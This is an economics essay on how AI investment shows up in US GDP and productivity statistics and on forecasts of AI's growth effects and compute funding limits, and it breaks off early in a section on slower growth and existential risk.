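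Much of this equipment came from abroad. GDP covers only what a country produces, so statisticians add up all spending and then subtract imports. If a company spends $50 million on imported servers and $20 million on American builders and electricians, investment rises by $70 million, imports rise by $50 million, and GDP rises by $20 million. The servers neither raise nor lower GDP, because subtracting imports only removes spending already counted as investment.

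Imports of all kinds took 2.58 percentage points off third-quarter growth. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that imports of computers, parts and semiconductors roughly offset investment in computers and software. His comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses more American labour, so AI investment as a whole probably added to growth.

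GDP calculations subtract imports of AI equipment, but they also count the same equipment as investment or inventory, which adds to GDP. Some reports overlook this addition. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* cites an estimate that these imports lowered US growth by about 1.5 percentage points, and concludes that AI is holding growth back.

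Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, made a fuller estimate for earlier quarters in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They added up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. According to their figures, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), AI-related spending contributed 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth in the last quarter of 2025, but imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, the net contribution was 0.73 points, out of growth that now stands at 2.5%, according to BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026). The figures for both quarters include some ordinary software and office computers, because the national accounts have no separate category for AI.

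Claims that AI accounts for half of American growth usually ignore imports. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates that technology investment equaled 50.2% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports.

Even a perfect accounting of investment and imports wouldn't show what growth would have been without AI. In The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, the economist Dean Baker argues that an AI-driven rise in share prices encouraged richer households to spend more, which would make AI's total effect on growth larger than the accounting suggests. He also thinks data centres have drawn construction workers away from other projects, and notes that computer prices rose at an annualised 13.1% after falling for decades. Such competition for workers and equipment would make the effect smaller.

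Knightley points out in the Khaleej Times report that a fall in AI investment would also reduce imports, so GDP would fall by less. He is right about imported equipment, but falling share prices could still reduce consumer spending.

### The missing Nvidia income

Subtracting imports is also flawed. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that official figures have understated recent American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, because they miss most of the income Nvidia earns in the United States by designing chips.

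Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, pays foreign contractors to make them, and usually sells them to foreign companies that build servers. Those companies sell the servers to American data centres. Epoch AI gives the example of a chip that costs Nvidia $10,000 to have made. Nvidia sells it for $40,000, and the data centre pays $50,000 for it as part of a server.

| Entry in the accounts | What it should be | What it is |
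|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| American exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| American imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

The $30,000 is the value Nvidia added, and it should count as an export. Customs officers don't record it because the chip never crosses the American border on its way to the server maker, and it doesn't show up as a licence fee because the contractors pay Nvidia nothing for its designs. Yet statisticians subtract the full price of the server as an import, including the part an American company earned. Apple's phones cause a much smaller error, because Apple adds most of its markup after a phone enters the United States, and its foreign subsidiaries send back their share as recorded payments for intellectual property.

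Epoch AI checked its account with the Bureau of Economic Analysis and found that Taiwan's statisticians also leave out Nvidia's markup, so the income is missing from gross world product too. International guidelines already call for counting such sales as exports, but the Bureau lacks the data to do so. Critics have objected that counting them this way would treat foreign manufacturing as American.

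The estimate uses Nvidia's American operating income as a reasonable but inexact stand-in for the missing value. That income was around $120 billion in the year to January 2026, or 0.4% of GDP. The error in the growth rate depends on how much this income rises each year rather than on its size. If Nvidia's profits stopped growing, measured GDP would still be too low, but its growth rate would be about right. Epoch AI projects that the error could approach 2 points a year by late 2028, but this assumes that those profits keep growing exponentially, so it is much less certain than the estimate of 0.3.

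Gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes, does include Nvidia's earnings. It grew by 4.4% in the third quarter, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). That is 0.1 percentage points more than GDP growth, but both measures have errors larger than this, so the difference can't confirm or refute Epoch AI's estimate.

Official productivity figures rely on the same spending data as GDP. Businesses outside farming produce roughly three quarters of GDP, so correcting the error would raise their recent productivity growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year. But the correction would reflect profits from designing chips, not offices and factories getting more done with AI.

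A more radical proposal is to value AI by what it can do. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) summarises work by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, who put the AI sector's output at about $250 billion in 2025, growing at roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. If a sector worth half a per cent of the economy grew that fast, it would add 13 percentage points to GDP growth. Incomes rose by nothing close to that, so the adjusted figure is better evidence of falling prices for computation than of benefits to users.

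### From faster tasks to more output

Experiments regularly find that AI speeds up individual tasks. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Gains like this add to economic growth only if workers use the saved time productively, firms turn the extra work into more or better products, and customers want those products.

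Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked AI's effect on software from coding to release to downloads. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. The theory of weak links predicts this pattern, since people still have to decide what to build, check the code and find users. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, however, because a company's internal software has no downloads, and a better version of a program may help its current users without attracting new ones.

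Surveys of whole firms find even less effect. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026), more than 80% of executives surveyed in four countries reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Many firms use AI only lightly. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37% of US workers used generative AI by August 2025, but many of them used it for only a small part of their work. Use has probably deepened since. In an August 2026 survey listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five workers said AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor.

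### Whether AI explains the productivity pickup

American output per hour is nearly 5% higher than if it had kept growing at its pre-pandemic pace. One way to estimate AI's share of that gain is to add up the time workers say it saves them. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) used this method to estimate that generative AI had raised American labour productivity by up to 1.3% since late 2022, or up to about a quarter of the gain. AI's contribution could be larger by now, but the estimate may be too high, because workers may overestimate the time they save or spend some of it not working.

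Soto and colleagues looked for AI's effect on productivity by comparing industries. They put information, finance and professional services in a high-exposure group, and industries such as construction and hospitality in a low-exposure group. Productivity grew faster in the high-exposure group, but the trends in all the groups had been fairly steady over time, so this difference existed before generative AI arrived. A widening gap in growth rates would be better evidence of an effect from AI, although it could also have other causes.

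The TFP data don't support a large effect either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that TFP grew half as fast in 2025 as in 2024, even though AI use was spreading quickly. One year of data is weak evidence, but TFP growth should have risen if AI had already made firms much more efficient.

Several other explanations fit the timing at least as well, because the higher average starts in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT. *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic* (Decker and Haltiwanger, 2023) documents a jump in new businesses from 2020, and young firms can raise productivity by drawing workers away from weaker ones. Companies have also invested heavily in computers, which gives each worker more capital whether or not that worker uses AI. Productivity also rises when demand grows faster than hiring, because firms produce more with the staff they have. In the third quarter of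 2026, consumer spending rose at an annualised 4.2% while hours worked hardly changed. Firms may have managed without hiring because of AI, or because they made better use of idle staff and equipment.

AI has therefore probably contributed to the pickup, but no study has shown that it caused most of it.

### The productivity J-curve

Weak evidence of gains from AI today is not a strong reason to doubt that gains will come later. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that a major new technology can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Firms have to retrain staff, clean up data and reorganise work before they benefit. This work is a kind of investment, but statisticians mostly count what it costs without counting the asset it creates.

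If a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a year, and five of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI, the firm makes 95 units that year. Its measured productivity falls by 5%, even though the redesign has lasting value. When the five return to production, the firm makes 110 units a year and measured productivity rises by 16%, but part of that rise is the return on the earlier, unrecorded investment.

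Measured productivity dips and then climbs past its old path, forming a J-shaped curve over time. The dip can last a long time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that at the end of 2017, decades after firms began buying computers, the level of American TFP would have been 15.9% higher than the official figure if it had included the hidden investment connected with computers and software.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among manufacturers that adopted earlier kinds of AI. These firms' productivity fell at first, especially at older ones, and improved later. This supports the theory for individual firms, but it doesn't show how long a whole economy would take to adjust to generative AI.

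The J-curve theory is hard to test on the economy as a whole, because weak productivity fits both the first part of the curve and a technology that never delivers, while strong productivity fits the second part. Its predictions about which firms improve, and when, are more useful. Firms that reorganised earliest should pull ahead first, and their gains should grow after they stop spending heavily on the changeover. If early adopters are still no more productive than similar firms several years later, the J-curve will be a weak explanation for the missing gains.

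### Multiplying tasks by savings

Most published forecasts of AI's effect start from tasks. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, set out the usual method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI cuts costs by 10% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, TFP rises by 0.5%. Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of work, but that companies would find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. He put the saving in labour costs at 27%, the average from two experiments. Labour makes up just over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying this by 4.6% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year. He reduced the ten-year gain to 0.53% because the experiments covered tasks that were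 unusually easy for AI to learn.

Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula in *AI and Growth* and found a median gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times as much. They argued that AI would reach far more work, that falling computing costs would make more of it worth automating, and that the savings could be larger. The right-hand column below shows one combination of inputs that produces their median.

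| Input | Acemoglu | Inputs that give about 0.7 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of that work where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's first input is three times as high as Acemoglu's, the second about twice and the third one and a half times. Multiplied together, these account for almost all of the tenfold difference between the estimates. Aghion and Bunel's full range runs from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. They also estimated 0.8 to 1.3 points by comparing AI with electricity and computers.

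Acemoglu's 23% now looks too low. It came from a study of computer vision, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The savings are more doubtful, because the study of software releases suggests that much of a gain on a task can disappear before it reaches customers. The formula also leaves out any new products or scientific discoveries that AI makes possible, so even with generous inputs it covers only the gains from doing existing work more cheaply.

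### What official bodies and surveys expect

Official estimates mostly fall between these two. The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) combined similar evidence on tasks with assumptions about how quickly firms would adopt AI, and estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook Update* of January 2026 treated a productivity boost from AI as an upside scenario, which would add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth in the medium term.

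Survey respondents had similar expectations. The executives who reported no effect from AI to date expected it to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about 0.5% a year. In the survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, the median economist expected American GDP to grow by around 2.5% a year. Even if AI progressed rapidly, economists expected growth to stay below 5%, far from the 30% that forecasters call explosive.

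### What investment implies

A very different forecast is based on how much technology companies are spending. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) asked how much more productive AI would have to become for that spending to pay off. One of them is a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania and the other works for the investment firm Point72.

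They used the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of the companies' equipment wears out each year and that spending just replaced it, the companies owned about $620 billion of equipment. Between 2024 and 2027, actual and expected spending comes to $2,452 billion. In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity. The productivity gain that justifies the spending is therefore

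(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

If the AI sector becomes 2.7 times as productive, it adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, because it started at only about 3% of output. Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Total rise in AI productivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2.7-fold |
| One | 50% | 7-fold |
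| Two | 25% | 19-fold |

With two further jumps, a sector that started at 3% of output grows by more than half of the original GDP. The abstract gives the extra growth in this case as 58 percentage points by 2030, but the introduction gives it as about 40.

The lowest scenario is based on companies' own spending plans, but the higher ones depend mostly on the assumed jumps. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, rather than estimating it from data. The 2.7 also depends on a 2027 spending figure of $1,090 billion that no company has formally announced. If spending in 2027 only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, the implied gain would drop to 2.4. The method also relies on managers' beliefs, which may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter cite the late 1990s, when firms built far more fibre-optic networks than customers needed.

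The table puts the forecasts side by side. Its figures for Wachter and Wachter spread their results over four years.

| Source | Method | Horizon | Key assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Tasks × savings | 10 years | Using AI pays for under 5% of work | Under 0.07 points of TFP a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Tasks × savings | 10 years | AI pays for far more work and saves more | 0.07–1.24 points a year, median 0.68 |
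| OECD economists | Tasks × savings, with adoption rates | 10 years | Firms adopt AI about as fast as earlier technologies | 0.25–0.6 points of TFP a year |
| International Monetary Fund | Upside scenario | Medium term | Countries adopt AI quickly | 0.1–0.8 points of world growth a year |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Survey of executives | 3 years | Executives can foresee the effect on their firms | About 0.5 points a year |
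| Karger and colleagues | Survey of economists | Medium term | Experts can judge an unfamiliar technology | Total growth of around 2.5% a year |
| Wachter and Wachter | Inference from investment | To 2030 | The companies' spending will pay off | About 1 to 12 points a year |

Most of the gap between the task-based forecasts and Wachter and Wachter's higher scenarios comes from how they combine AI with the rest of the economy. Wachter and Wachter add the AI sector's output to everyone else's, so more AI is always as useful as more food or housing. They allow for bottlenecks only through the chance that no further jump occurs. In Jones and Tonetti's formula for weak links, with a σ of 0.5, making a sector with 3% of the economy's costs infinitely productive would raise output by only 3%, less than in Wachter and Wachter's lowest scenario. But that calculation assumes AI never spreads beyond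 the work it started with. If it spreads, 3% is the wrong share to use, and growth depends on how quickly AI takes over tasks in the other 97%.

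## How economic growth limits the money and chips for AI

AI developers buy much more computing power every year. How fast they can keep adding to it depends on their spending and on price-performance, the computing power that one dollar buys:

growth factor of computing power = growth factor of spending × growth factor of price-performance

If a company doubles its spending and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much, it gets 2.8 times as much new computing power. The amount of computing power a dollar buys depends mainly on chip makers' designs, factories and prices, so it can improve much faster than the economy grows. But spending has to come out of somebody's income, so it can grow faster than GDP only while its share of GDP rises.

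### How much of GDP goes to AI

Investment in AI infrastructure (data-centre buildings, computers and networking equipment) was about 0.8% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's data note *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026). Investment in all computing infrastructure was about 1.5% of GDP, up from an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022.

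Epoch AI estimated AI spending by extending the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending to the present and attributing all spending above it to AI. The estimate is too high if companies bought more office computers than the trend implies, and too low if they bought fewer to save money for AI.

Other definitions give larger shares. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, Slok (2026), chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at 1.4% of GDP in 2025. Analysts expect it to be about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029. His measure includes equipment abroad and equipment for purposes other than AI, but Soto and colleagues note that it increasingly misses data centres that the companies lease. The economics blog Apricitas adds all investment in software and gets about 3.5% of GDP.

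Slok compares the AI boom with two earlier ones. American spending on telecom networks peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, and housing investment peaked at 6.6% in 2005. By these precedents, AI spending could still rise a long way, but no boom's share of GDP has kept rising indefinitely.

### An illustration with a ceiling

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose AI infrastructure can never take more than 5% of American GDP, and spending on it grows by 75% a year until it reaches that limit. That growth rate is slightly slower than the recent pace. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent 84% more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

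If nominal GDP, which includes inflation, grows by 5% a year, the share rises from 0.8% to 5% in

ln(5 / 0.8) / ln(1.75 / 1.05) ≈ 3.6 years

If GDP grows by only 2%, AI spending reaches the ceiling about two months sooner, because the same spending is a larger share of a smaller economy. After that, spending can grow only as fast as GDP. The table shows how much computing power the industry could buy per year twenty years after reaching the ceiling, as a multiple of what it bought at the start.

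| Nominal GDP growth | Price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year | Price-performance improves 1.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 2,220 | 102 |
| 2% a year | 1,240 | 57 |

If GDP grows 5% a year instead of 2% for twenty years, spending and the computing power it buys both end up 1.8 times as high. If chip price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year instead of 1.2-fold over the same period, computing power ends up about 22 times as high. Slower chip innovation would therefore hold AI back far more than slower GDP growth.

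The illustration is crude. The 5% ceiling is a guess, and American AI companies also earn money abroad. If GDP grows more slowly only because inflation is lower, chips would probably be cheaper too, so the real difference would be smaller. The table also includes only new purchases, although companies use chips for years.

Developers can also train larger models by using a larger share of existing chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a leading training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chips. Training runs have grown 4–5-fold a year, while installed capacity has grown 2.3-fold. At those rates, it would take more than five years for one training run to need every chip, so training could keep growing quickly for a while after growth in total computing power slowed.

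The biggest omission is that economic growth can also affect price-performance. Ideas for better chips get harder to find only slowly, with a β of about 0.2, but chip makers must still expand research by about 7% a year to keep improving price-performance 1.4-fold a year. If research effort stopped growing, perhaps because the workforce had, price-performance would improve about 70-fold over twenty years instead of 840-fold. A stagnant economy could therefore harm AI more by halting the growth of chip research than by limiting AI budgets.

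Shortages can also worsen price-performance. Soto and colleagues report that the high-speed memory that AI chips need is becoming a constraint, and that two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Computer prices were rising in the third quarter of 2026, so some of the extra spending went to higher prices instead of more computing power.

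### What happens when funding stops growing

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) made a similar calculation for the largest training systems. He estimated that their computing power was growing about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Performance per dollar improved only about 1.4-fold a year, so most of the growth came from higher spending. A leading system cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and Nesov expected one to cost $22–28 billion in 2026. On the same trend, one would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

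Nesov thought companies might just be able to afford the $140 billion, but not the $770 billion unless AI had become far more useful by then. If funding then stopped growing, computing power would grow only as fast as price-performance. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would take 22 years, until about 2050. If spending grew in line with GDP, repeating it would take about 20 years with 5% growth and 21 years with 2% growth.

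Companies now seem able to sustain the AI spending boom for longer than Nesov expected. Meta alone plans capital spending of $135–145 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald, who thinks the four largest spenders will probably reach a combined $1 trillion in 2027. Several companies could therefore afford a $140 billion system, though they also need chips to serve customers. A longer spending boom would delay the slowdown but not prevent it.

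Two readers of Nesov's post made good objections. One pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins would probably shrink, making data centres 30–60% cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60% cut would shorten the 22 years by less than three. The other used the growth of chip production to estimate that computing power would grow about 1.56-fold a year after the boom. At that rate, the 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years, still almost three times as long as before.

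### How slower growth in computing power would delay AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress, using METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. Between 2019 and 2025, the length of tasks that AI completed with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months, while the computing power developers used for research and training also grew exponentially.

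In their model, task length depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms through experiments, which also need computing power. A slowdown in computing power therefore holds back both, and the result is a simple proportion:

growth rate of task length = constant × growth rate of computing power

If the growth rate of computing power halves, task length takes twice as long to double. Combining this with Nesov's figures gives a rough estimate of how a spending ceiling would affect the doubling time. If task length doubles every seven months when computing power grows 3.55-fold a year, it would double every 23 months if spending followed 5% GDP growth and price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year. The doubling time would be 25 months with 2% GDP growth, or 38 months with 5% GDP growth but only a 1.2-fold yearly improvement in price-performance.

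Whitfill and colleagues based their own forecast on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030. They assumed that computing power would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that, and that price-performance would improve as fast as it had in 2018–2025. In their forecast, computing power grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability by 2033, instead of by 2029 on the old trend. The delay for 80% reliability is seven years, because AI reaches that milestone later and so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

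Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their theoretical model on two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the AI models differ in size but use much the same algorithms. If the theory is right, each doubling of training compute should increase the length of tasks the AI can complete by the same factor. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in task length, and 95% after they corrected for some AI models having too little training data for their size. They don't consider this decisive, because the data cover only two families and the largest AI models improved somewhat less than predicted.

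The forecast's main weakness is its assumption that only computing power limits research on algorithms, which rules out a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips. More recent estimates of the doubling time for task length are as short as four months, which would bring both the trend date and the delayed date forward. If task length grew faster without a matching acceleration in computing power, that would also count against the model. The forecast is therefore better evidence of how long a delay would be than of when any milestone will arrive.

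Slower growth in chips would also take time to slow AI progress. The reader who brought up Nvidia's margins guessed that if companies stopped adding both chips and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, partly because companies could still find better uses for the chips and staff they had.

### Bigger projects take longer

Developers also need more time to turn money into computing power as projects grow. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result.

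| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing power | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Get a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Get a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

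Long lead times slow growth because investors want to see a return before they pay for something ten times larger. If the result takes three years instead of one, the next investment starts two years later. When Epoch AI made its estimate, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion by about 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

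Companies have since shown that they will order before they see returns. Google alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald. But delays have started to appear, and Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, which shows that determined companies can shorten some lead times. Epoch AI accepts that each tenfold increase might add only four months, but doubts that companies can avoid a slowdown altogether.

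Expected growth matters more when lead times are long. A company that rents chips can cancel when sales fall, but one that backs a new factory has to predict demand five years ahead.

### How growth returns to AI as investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model whose three parts form a cycle. In the first, investment pays for chips and for hardware and software research, which together produce a stock of effective computing power. In the second, a larger stock lets AI take over more tasks and do more of each. In the third, this automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI.

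Growth raises AI investment in two ways. A richer economy has more to invest, and AI that can do more tasks offers a better return. The first effect is modest at the start. If AI spending stays at 5% of GDP and AI raises GDP by 10%, AI spending also rises by 10%. At its recent rate, chip price-performance improves by that much in about three and a half months. This feedback loop becomes strong only if AI takes over a large part of the economy's work.

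GATE also includes adjustment costs, which make each new chip or building more expensive when the economy expands quickly. A single planner chooses all investment to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. With perfect foresight, the planner invests $25 trillion immediately, an amount Epoch AI has described as dubious. Users can add uncertainty about how much computing power automation needs, which usually makes the planner invest more cautiously.

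Yafah Edelman, who leads Epoch AI's work on data and trends, disagrees with how GATE treats investment. In an Epoch AI podcast, she proposed a rule of thumb that investors put in roughly ten times AI's current revenue. Under this rule, AI revenue limits investment long before GDP does.

GATE models how AI-driven growth pays for more AI. It leaves out productivity growth from any other source, so it can't show what would happen to AI if the rest of the economy stagnated.

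### What else a weak economy changes

Slow long-run growth and recessions can affect borrowing costs differently. In the type of growth model that GATE uses, slower growth lowers interest rates, because people who don't expect to get much richer save more. That would make data centres cheaper to finance. A recession can also lower the rate on safe government bonds, but lenders then usually demand a larger premium from risky borrowers.

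AI companies depend more on lenders than they used to. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have borrowed around $500 billion since 2024, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). Investors became much choosier between September and early December 2026. The table shows how much the premium over safe bonds rose in those three months, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*.

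| Borrower | Median rise in the premium, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chip makers | 0.30 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips | 5.57 |

CoreWeave's unsecured bonds now yield around 17.5%, though it expects to pay 7–7.5% on a loan secured by chips. *Unternehmensanleihen* (2026), an article on the German finance site aktiencheck, reports that yields on the best-rated data-centre bonds rose from under 5% to nearly 7% during 2026. It cites a Morgan Stanley strategist who thinks new bonds will become much harder to sell at about 8%.

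Higher interest rates add less to the cost of chips than to the cost of buildings. Google expects servers to last about six years. If a company pays for a server in equal instalments over that time, a rise in interest rates from 5% to 7% increases each instalment by about 6%. For a building financed over thirty years, the increase is 24%. At 17.5%, the instalments on the server are 43% higher than at 5%. For strong borrowers, higher interest rates therefore add little to costs compared with changes in chip prices, but smaller companies may be unable to borrow at all.

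Shareholders can also lose patience. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results. Investors were also worried about Amazon's holiday sales forecast and slower growth in Google's search business. Much of the money for AI comes from older businesses like these, so a recession that cut shopping and advertising would reduce the cash available for chips even if demand for AI stayed strong.

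A weak economy could make electricity easier for AI data centres to get in the short term. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects them to use between 1.2% and somewhat over 2% of the world's electricity by 2030. If all other demand grew one percentage point a year more slowly for five years, that would free up about 5% of supply. But much of that electricity would not be where data centres need it, and utilities that expect weak demand build fewer power plants. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, so a shortage could last well into a recovery.

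The effect on research staff is similar. AI companies can hire more easily when other employers cut jobs, but an ageing population eventually supplies fewer graduates. Whitfill and colleagues show that if algorithmic progress depends on researchers as well as experiments, slower growth in staff also slows that progress. Computing power made up just over half of Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026, so the company spent more on it than on salaries.

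So far, AI investment has depended little on the rest of the economy. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) notes that AI investment surged while high borrowing costs and uncertainty held back other private investment. *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) reports an analyst's finding that the weakness outside AI was broad.

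### Whether AI revenue can pay for the build-out

If AI revenue can pay for the chips, slow growth in the rest of the economy may not matter. Anthropic provides the best evidence for this because it published detailed accounts before its planned stock market listing. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. American GDP and output per hour grew at ordinary rates over the same period.

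Serving customers is also profitable. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on it in the first half of 2026 and kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). After partner fees and marketing, it kept 66 cents. Most of its computing bill was for research, training and internal use. A company could cut that spending in a crisis, but it might then fall behind its rivals.

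Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), or $67 billion a year at that pace. Revenue would have to grow by more than half to cover those deals, before paying staff or partners. It rose 147% between the first and second quarters but only 45% between the second and third. If it kept growing 45% a quarter, it would match the cost of the deals within two quarters. But if demand were nearing saturation, Anthropic would still owe much of the money, because many of its agreements require payment whether or not it uses the chips.

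Some of the industry's revenue also depends on its own investors. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. Anthropic's sales to its own customers are still real, but if investors lost confidence, cloud companies could lose a customer and an investment at the same time.

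The four largest spenders' combined spending is growing faster than the cash to pay for it. Fitzgerald puts their planned capital spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and to be about $163 billion short. These companies can borrow that much, but they can't keep borrowing more every year.

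Edelman's rule gives a more optimistic view. Ten times Anthropic's current yearly revenue is about $670 billion, close to what the four companies plan to spend in 2026, even without counting other AI developers' revenue. By the standard she thinks investors use, current spending isn't excessive. But the rule depends on revenue continuing to grow quickly, and it would justify much less investment if growth slowed.

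AI revenue can probably support several more years of fast growth in spending even if the rest of the economy is weak, because AI companies' sales are still tiny compared with GDP. That growth becomes harder to support as spending nears the illustration's ceiling of 5% of American GDP. This is about $1.5 trillion a year, or roughly 11–12% of all American wages and salaries. Customers would pay that much only if AI did a large amount of work that people do now or made new products possible.

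High revenue from AI wouldn't guarantee fast economic growth. If AI does $100 worth of work for $95, its developer earns $95 but the customer saves only $5. AI revenue could pay for the chips if AI replaced workers at slightly lower cost, but this would add little to total output unless those workers found other productive jobs.

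## Whether slower growth makes dangerous technology safer

The usual argument for slower growth is that it gives people more time to prepare. If engineers take forty years instead of twenty to develop a dangerous technology, scientists have twice as long to study how it fails, and governments twice as long to pass laws and negotiate treaties. Past progress has produced nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses, so slower progress should delay the next danger of that kind.

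Most economists who study this question focus on existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The main objection to slowing growth is that people are already in danger while they wait.

### How risk builds up when progress stops

Suppose existing technology carries a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe every year, and nothing ever changes that. The chance of a catastrophe within n years is

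1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

This is about 10% over a century and 63% over a millennium.

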